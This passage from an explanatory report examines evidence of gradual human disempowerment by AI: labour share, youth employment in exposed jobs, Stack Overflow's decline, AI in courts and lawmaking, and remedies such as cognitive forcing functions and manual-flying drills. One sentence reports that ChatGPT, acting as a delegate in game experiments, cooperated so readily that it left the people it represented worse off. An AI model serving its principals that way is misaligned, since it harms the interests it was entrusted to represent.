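The business cycle is another possible cause. Before 2000, the labour share usually rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again later. Liberty Street Economics finds that the years since the pandemic broadly fit this pattern so far. As in the two previous downturns, the share fell within industries, not because business moved to industries that employ fewer people. However, that comparison ends in 2024, before the steepest part of the recent fall. If the share keeps falling through more years of low unemployment, the cycle will become a poor explanation. That still would not show that AI is the cause, since the share also failed to recover after the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

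Part of the decline in labor's share of income may reflect a change in how income is classified. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein describes an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the decline comes from business owners who changed their firms' legal form to save tax. Income that used to count as their pay now counts as profit. Barr says a downward trend remains after such adjustments.

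Workers' share is even lower by a second measure. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That year may be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. But gross domestic income includes taxes on sales and imports. The think tank ITIF points out in *the false panic over workers declining share of income* that these taxes grew by 87% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68%. Part of the share that workers lost therefore went to the government, not to shareholders.

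Even if AI caused the labour share to fall, the fall would be only a rough guide to people's influence. The labour share counts a chief executive's salary as labour income, so it can hold steady while ordinary workers' share falls. It also does not show who receives the rest of the income. Davidson argued that people would keep their economic power as owners if AI replaced their labour, but ownership is very uneven. Barr cited a survey in which the richest tenth of US households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the poorer half about 2%. Most people would lose much more from a falling labour share than they would gain from rising profits.

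### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records can show changes in particular jobs sooner than national income figures. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company, to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work AI could do. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to replace work rather than assist with it.

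Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended *Canaries in the Coal Mine* to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This figure measures the gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers whom employers dismissed. If each group began with 100,000 jobs and the less exposed group grew to 110,000, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group with about 89,000.

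The two headline figures are not directly comparable because the researchers calculated them differently. By the later method, the gap grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later, according to the Chinese writer 冷眸 in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026). The article also lists the researchers' caveats. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates the wide use of generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. The result also depends more on how they set up the analysis once they adjust for firms' overall hiring.

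Interest rates began to rise months before ChatGPT appeared, and critics have suggested that this caused firms to hire fewer beginners. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen answer that rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. Technology firms might be unusually sensitive to interest rates, but the 2025 result held when the researchers left those firms out.

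Unemployment figures are more reassuring. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a national household survey to measure unemployment among recent graduates in June to August 2026. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

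Both findings can be true. A graduate who takes a shop job after failing to become a programmer disappears from one set of figures without entering the other. That person's main loss may be training. If employers hire fewer beginners because AI writes first drafts and builds simple spreadsheets, fewer people will learn to judge good work by doing those tasks, as their seniors did. Although the payroll records count jobs rather than skills, they are therefore an early warning of never-skilling across whole professions.

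### Call centres

Customer service is the clearest test of whether job losses spread beyond beginners, because chatbots can handle many routine enquiries from start to finish. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment in the world's call centres was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The fall began in rich countries and ended more than ten years of growth. In the middle-income countries studied, half the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

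The timing of the job losses is consistent with AI being the cause, but firms had also been moving customers to websites and apps for years, and some hired heavily during the pandemic. Moving jobs abroad could explain losses in rich countries but not a worldwide decline. However, in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, the industry association says its member firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, November 2026). That figure includes other outsourced office work, so the number of people answering phones could still have fallen.

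A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is much smaller than the replacement of almost all workers that the theory assumes. The drop in pay may matter more for bargaining power, because someone who finds another office job at a lower wage still has work but has less to gain by threatening to leave.

### Computer science enrolment

The recent fall in US computer science enrolment looks like anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop learning skills that they expect AI to replace. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures that Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%. The undergraduate decline is speeding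 up, as the figures imply a fall of about 7% in the first year.

Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so the cause must be specific to the subject. Students may be forecasting what AI will do by the time they graduate, or reacting to how few programming jobs are open now. Only acting on a forecast counts as anticipatory disinvestment in the strict sense, and enrolment totals are not enough to distinguish the two.

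Other causes could account for part of the fall. US graduate programmes in computing depend heavily on foreign students, so tighter visa rules could help explain why they shrank most. Some students may have moved to data science, which US education statistics classify separately. According to the Computing Research Association, the number of new computer science majors at research universities also halved between 2000 and 2007, after the dot-com crash, and enrolment later reached new highs.

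Surveys asking applicants why they chose another subject would help, as would separate figures for domestic students. A similar fall in a field such as law or accounting, while its graduates could still find jobs easily, would be a stronger sign of anticipatory disinvestment. Choosing another subject can also be wise, since a student who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer has not lost influence, and society may need the nurse more.

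### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The models of knowledge collapse predict that people who get good private answers will add less to shared knowledge. Stack Overflow is a good place to look for this effect because its posts are public. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) counted questions and answers on the site before and after ChatGPT's release.

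To separate the effect of ChatGPT from a general decline in question-and-answer sites, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. For example, if posts on the comparison sites had dropped by 4%, posts on Stack Overflow would have dropped by 28%.

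The researchers regard 25% as a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. Their tests also suggest that the site lost more than beginners' questions and duplicates. Other users rated the remaining posts no better or worse than before, and experienced members cut back about as much as newcomers. The fall was largest for the most popular programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training material.

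The decline has since deepened greatly. Stack Overflow received about 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, roughly 100,000 when ChatGPT appeared and fewer than 5,000 in December 2025, according to its public database. The halving before ChatGPT happened partly because strict moderators drove some users away and the most common questions already had answers. Nobody has repeated the comparison for later years, and doing so would be difficult now that people in most countries can use a capable chatbot. The 25% figure is therefore better evidence of AI's effect than the much larger fall that followed.

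### Has the knowledge vanished or moved?

A programmer who asks a chatbot about a fault instead of posting the question publicly may still get a good answer, and the next person with the same fault can ask the chatbot too. The reasoning may therefore still exist, but out of public view. Kallel and El Louadi also note that people who save time may spend it on harder problems and publish what they learn. If researchers showed that this happens regularly, the main mechanism of the knowledge-collapse model would fail.

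Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no similar decline in public discussion in programmers' groups on Reddit. They suggest that people go there partly for company, which is harder for a chatbot to replace than quick answers. If they are right, communities whose members know one another should keep more of their shared knowledge than sites built only to supply answers.

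Moving knowledge into private chats changes who controls it, even if nothing is lost. Anyone can read, correct or copy a Stack Overflow answer. An AI company may learn from millions of private conversations which fixes work, but its competitors, university researchers and the public cannot inspect those conversations. Programmers could then have as much knowledge available as before but depend on a few companies for access to it.

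Wikipedia has held up better. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) found no fall in views, visitors, edits or editors across twelve language editions after ChatGPT came out, though views grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) found that new and popular articles lost more readers and edits if ChatGPT could reproduce their content.

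In *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, and young people's preference for video. The foundation had just improved its bot detection, so comparisons with older published figures are unreliable. Many editors start as readers who notice a mistake, so fewer readers could mean fewer editors. The number of active editors is the more important figure to watch, because fewer views do not in themselves reduce knowledge.

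### AI in lawmaking and the courts

No government regularly publishes a count of the laws AI has drafted or the cases it has decided, so most of the evidence comes from individual incidents. These varied widely in how much human review they involved.

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a ChatGPT-written ordinance about stolen water meters. According to the Associated Press's *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance that was secretly written by ChatGPT* (2023), the councillor who proposed it had not changed a word and did not tell his 35 colleagues until after the vote. The council kept its formal check, because members still read and voted on the ordinance as they would on any other bill, but they did not know that a machine had written it.

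ProPublica reported in *Government by AI?* (2026) that officials at the US Department of Transportation wanted to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and that a presenter had told staff it could do 80% to 90% of the writing. Staff would review the drafts, and US law generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments. But the department wanted to produce drafts much faster, which would leave reviewers less time for each. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a hurried official could miss a plausible-looking mistake in a safety rule.

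Courts have also had trouble with AI. In January 2023 a Colombian judge quoted ChatGPT in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. The country's Constitutional Court later let the ruling stand because the judge had reached the decision before consulting the chatbot, but it held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning. In October 2025 two US federal judges admitted in letters to the Senate that their staff had used AI to prepare orders containing serious errors. Both courts had released the drafts before the usual review, and the judges withdrew the orders after lawyers pointed out the mistakes.

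The greatest documented harm came from much simpler software. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, then demanded repayment if the result did not match what they had reported. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, but the scheme made recipients prove that they did not owe the money. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Legal challenges ended the scheme after about four years, and the government returned the money it had collected, so people had not permanently lost their influence over the system.

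These incidents don't show how common such delegation is, because competent AI drafts rarely make the news. Many newspapers also repeated a false story that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for small claims, which the country's justice ministry denied.

The US government's list of its own AI systems is the closest thing to a count of AI use in government. In December 2024 it contained more than 1,700 uses, and agencies classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. A single entry could be a program that sorts ten applications a year or ten million, and the total does not show how often staff overrule the software.

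### Measures that nobody has yet

Kulveit and colleagues proposed a broader set of measures for tracking human influence. The table compares the main ones with the evidence now available.

| Proposed measure | What exists |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Official quarterly figures in the US |
| AI's share of economic output, separate from labour and capital | No official series |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | No regular figures |
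| Spending by AI systems without human supervision | No regular figures |
| Share of widely consumed content made by people | Rough estimates of what people publish, not of what they read or watch |
| Number and depth of relationships with AI | Occasional surveys, mostly of use |
| Complexity of legislation | Counts of length and readability, with no agreed link to AI |
| AI's role in courts, policy and security | Partial lists and individual cases |
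| Power of elections and other democratic controls | General ratings of democracy, not designed to detect the effects of AI |

Payment companies could fill some of the gaps by labelling purchases made by AI agents, and company boards could fill others by recording which decisions they changed after receiving an AI system's recommendation. Measuring AI's share of output is harder. If an insurer uses a chatbot to settle claims, its accounts show fees paid to a software company and a higher profit, but not how much of the work the chatbot did.

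Elections offer some evidence that people still have influence. Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026) that the US midterms of November 2026 "swung partly on a backlash to the rapid AI buildout". *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but expected strong AI laws to become much more likely. Election results show that voters can replace their representatives, but not whether elections still control policy. To measure that, researchers would have to trace what voters asked for through the resulting laws to what agencies and companies then did.

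Kulveit and colleagues also want early warnings, such as counts of AI's use in lobbying, that losses in one area are causing losses in another. None of the records described here was designed to provide such warnings. An analyst can see that labour's share of income fell while AI companies grew richer. But before calling this the feedback loop that the theory predicts, the analyst would need to link those companies' profits to particular campaigns, and those campaigns to particular laws.

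## Tests of ways to keep human skill and influence

The evidence is strongest for remedies against automation bias and weakest for those meant to protect people's influence, because researchers can test a new screen layout in a few weeks but can't run a controlled trial on a country's institutions.

### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts people before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them on 199 online participants in the United States. People looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button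 before seeing the advice.

| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with a forcing function and 64% of the time without one. The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. They did not improve accuracy overall, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three designs performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that making people answer first works better than making them wait.

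People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, write that users often found the most effective designs frustrating, but the ratings from the meal experiment suggest only mild dislike. People rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the ordinary ones, a gap that could be due to chance. A company may still hesitate to add such features because people generally prefer to avoid mental effort, according to an analysis of more than 100 studies described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*.

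Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on a more current use of AI, with 214 participants reviewing an AI system's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and they did not make the task feel harder. But participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed. Asking both sets of questions may have been worse than asking one. A company that chose between these designs by surveying its customers would probably pick the less effective one.

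Forcing functions do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly among participants who do not enjoy thinking hard.

### Keeping the two judgements separate

Another approach is never to show people the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI system judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person decides, also without advice.

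Berger and colleagues simulated this arrangement with ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements about fake videos. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. But it also needed a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. At the average rate of about a third, a hospital would pay for roughly 330 extra judgements per 1,000 cases and get about 45 more cases right.

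However, the arrangement is worse at catching the AI's mistakes. People who were right at first and then saw wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. The overall gain comes from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. The first person also practises unaided on every case, which might preserve skill, but Berger and colleagues did not measure that.

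The gain in accuracy may not last as AI improves. Suppose again that doctors are right 80% of the time and that everyone's errors are independent. With a program that is right 90% of the time, the arrangement gets 92.8% of cases right, which is better than the program alone. With a program that is right 99% of the time, it gets 95.7% right, which is worse than the program alone. Once the program is right more than about 94% of the time, a hospital that cared only about accuracy would do better to remove the doctors.

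### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

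Knowing that an aid can fail is probably weak protection on its own. The students in the simulated cockpit knew this, and the doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output, yet many in both groups followed bad advice. Neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison, so awareness may have helped somewhat. The Act does not require a forcing function or a separate first judgement, though a company could use either to comply.

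The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But both already know what the system concluded, and in the cockpit experiments pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone.

None of this has yet been tested in practice, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems shortly before the first of them were due to apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring and credit, and the later one covers AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Employers will therefore have more than an extra year to build routines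 around these systems before the law requires that someone be able to overrule them.

### Regular practice without the machine

Aviation has been trying the longest to preserve a skill that automation has made rare. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The same audit cites a 2010 study in which pilots' manual flying averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standards. In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later the auditors found that it had never checked whether airlines did so.

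The FAA's current advice, *Flightpath Management* (2022), encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, if weather, traffic and workload allow. It also warns airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The same caution applies to the rule that people should do 20% of their tasks without AI, since Park and colleagues tested it only in a simulation.

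Practising manual flying on real flights carries some risk. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European regulator EASA asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots can practise safely and to monitor whether flying becomes less precise. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever they can. Regulators could learn a lot by comparing how well pilots from these airlines fly by hand in the same simulator.

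Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes why pilots still don't practise manual flying. The survey covered just over 20 airlines, too few for its percentages to mean much, but respondents' comments identify specific obstacles. Pilots fear that a slightly untidy approach will show up in the airline's flight data and make them look bad. Many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying with passengers on board. Less experienced pilots practise least, although they have the most to learn. A hospital that encouraged doctors to work without AI but ranked them by speed would give them a similar reason not to practise.

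One finding from medicine hints that practice alone may not be enough. The Polish endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell even though they had far more unaided practice than a 20% rule would require. But the Japanese doctors, who also worked both with and without AI, showed no such decline. A hospital group could test whether practice helps by randomly assigning doctors different numbers of AI-free days and then measuring their unaided work. For beginners, changing the tool is the better-tested remedy, as with the GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers.

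### Drills for the day the system fails

Practice keeps individuals skilled, but a team can also use drills to test whether it can carry on as a whole. US airlines must run these drills. Their pilots must practice flying by hand in a set list of situations, including stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed readings, both of which the crew of Air France 447 faced in 2009. The US government adopted the rule in 2013 but gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

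The FAA acknowledges that pilots know many of the exercises in such drills in advance and repeat them often, so passing may not show how they would cope with anything else. It recommends adding surprises, such as asking a crew to fly an approach by hand from 20 miles out without their usual guidance. This fits the earlier experiment, in which pilots handled familiar emergencies well but struggled when the same ones came unexpectedly.

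Other industries can copy the method with modest disruption. Suppose the clinic from the first section switched off its patient-sorting system for one unannounced morning a month and saw half as many patients as usual that morning. It would lose about 1% of its appointments. The staff would get some practice, and the clinic would find out whether anyone can still judge which patients are most urgent and whether the paper forms exist.

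Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to test their plans for computer failures at least once a year, and to have a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier on which a critical function depends. The Finnish accounting team would have benefited from such an exit plan. But a bank can satisfy the exit rule by arranging a second AI supplier, which protects its customers without preserving any human skill.

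### Should the law make AI less accurate?

The most radical proposal for protecting shared knowledge is to cap the accuracy of AI advice so that people still have a reason to learn. Its only support is a mathematical model by Acemoglu and colleagues, and Kallel and El Louadi call the proposal politically infeasible.

A cap would also be hard to enforce, even if governments agreed on one. Accuracy differs from task to task, so a regulator would need separate limits for skin cancer diagnosis, tax law and bridge design, and would have to update its tests with every new model. People could run uncapped models on their own computers if developers had released them for download. If a company degraded its answers by adding random noise to each one, a user could remove much of the noise by asking the same question ten times and averaging the answers. The company could prevent this by repeating the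 same distorted answer, but users could still compare it with another company's. Courts would also have to decide who is liable when a patient dies because of an error introduced to comply with the cap.

The MIT Stone Center's summary of the model points to less drastic options, such as mandatory training and better ways to share what people learn. A medical licensing body could, for example, require each doctor to publish one worked-out case a year. Researchers could measure whether other doctors learned from these cases and whether chatbots had written most of them.

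### Four approaches to keeping influence

Kulveit and colleagues group possible remedies for the loss of human influence into four approaches, which they present as research directions. They stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

The first approach is to measure how much influence people still have, using indicators such as labour's share of income. Measurement costs little and slows nobody down, but most of the proposed indicators do not exist yet.

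The second approach is to limit AI's influence. Governments could require human decisions in critical matters, restrict AI systems from owning assets or trading in some markets, and tax the income that AI generates. They could spend the money on payments to citizens and on subsidies for human work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it. For example, a bank could keep a human loan officer to satisfy the law but allow only ten seconds to review each application.

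The third approach is to strengthen human control. Suggestions include faster and more representative democratic procedures, laws and scientific results that people can understand without AI, and better forecasting tools. People might also have AI delegates that argue for their interests at machine speed. Parts of this approach can be tested now. The Habermas Machine helped small groups agree on statements, but gave the groups no power to act on them. AI delegates may represent people poorly, since ChatGPT cooperated so readily in the game experiments that it left the people it represented worse off. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a direct democracy could be more exposed to harmful changes in culture, because whatever shifted public opinion would shift policy too.

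Kulveit and colleagues call the fourth approach system-wide or "ecosystem" alignment. It aims to work out how a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems could keep serving human interests. This is the least developed of the four approaches. They say that there is still no convincing picture of what success would look like, so nobody could yet design a test for it.

### Who pays for restraint?

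Most of these remedies require a sacrifice now for a benefit that comes later, often to somebody else. If one clinic holds a monthly drill and its neighbour does not, the neighbour treats more patients and looks better run until both clinics' systems fail. Countries face a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

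| Remedy | Who pays | Who benefits | Would anyone do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing functions | Users, in effort | Users and their clients | Yes, where mistakes are expensive |
| Separate judgements | The employer | The employer and its clients | Yes, until AI is much better than staff |
| Unaided practice and drills | The employer | The employer, if the system fails | Sometimes |
| Publishing what people learn | The person who writes it up | Everyone in the field | Rarely |
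| A cap on AI accuracy | Present users and developers | Mostly later generations | No |
| National limits and taxes on AI | Firms in that country | Its citizens | Only if the losses are small |

Remedies that improve results straight away avoid the problem best. A school has good reason to prefer a tutor that gives hints, because its students will do better in exams. Fallback capacity also partly avoids the problem, since a firm that can manage without its supplier can negotiate from a stronger position when it renews the contract. But managers tend to undervalue protection against rare events, especially if they expect to change jobs before one happens.

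A rule also helps when it covers every competitor in a market. All US airlines have to provide stall training, so none can undercut its rivals by skipping it. The EU's oversight duty will apply to any company that sells a high-risk system in the EU, wherever it is based, so European developers will not lose customers at home to foreign developers that ignore the duty. They could still lose customers abroad, and European firms that use AI under these rules may face rivals elsewhere that don't have to follow them. The Act also exempts military systems, where countries have the strongest reasons not to limit themselves unless others do the same.

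### Which skills can people safely lose?

Nobody has time to practise everything that machines now do, and practising obsolete skills takes time away from useful ones. Automation can also be worth some loss of skill. EASA wants pilots to practise more, but it also credits automation with substantially improving flight safety. Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point about societies, which need to keep enough ability to recover from a disaster but could do so without rebuilding the institutions and technologies they had before.

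Four questions can help decide whether a skill is worth the cost of keeping:

1. If the system failed, would people need the skill before they could relearn it or find help?
2. Do people need it to notice the system's mistakes, or to tell the system what they want?
3. Do learners need it as a step towards another skill worth keeping?
4. Would losing it leave people unable to refuse a supplier's terms or change the system?

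If every answer is no, people can let the skill lapse. If any answer is yes, enough people must keep it in the places where they would be needed, but not everyone has to.

| Skill | Reason to keep it | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a stalled aircraft | The crew has only minutes | Every airline pilot |
| Judging which patients are most urgent | Patients cannot wait while staff relearn | Several people on every shift |
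| Finding faults in code | People use it to check the AI's work | Most programmers, for now |
| Calculating tax differences on company assets | The firm may want to change its software | One or two people, with a written manual |
| Arithmetic by hand | Children need it to learn later mathematics | Everyone at school, with little practice afterwards |
| The commands of one code library | None, if the instructions remain available | Nobody in particular |

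The answers will change as AI does. But even if one AI system could reliably check another's code, a company that bought both from the same supplier would still need some people who could find faults themselves. Without them, it would have no independent way to tell whether either system worked.
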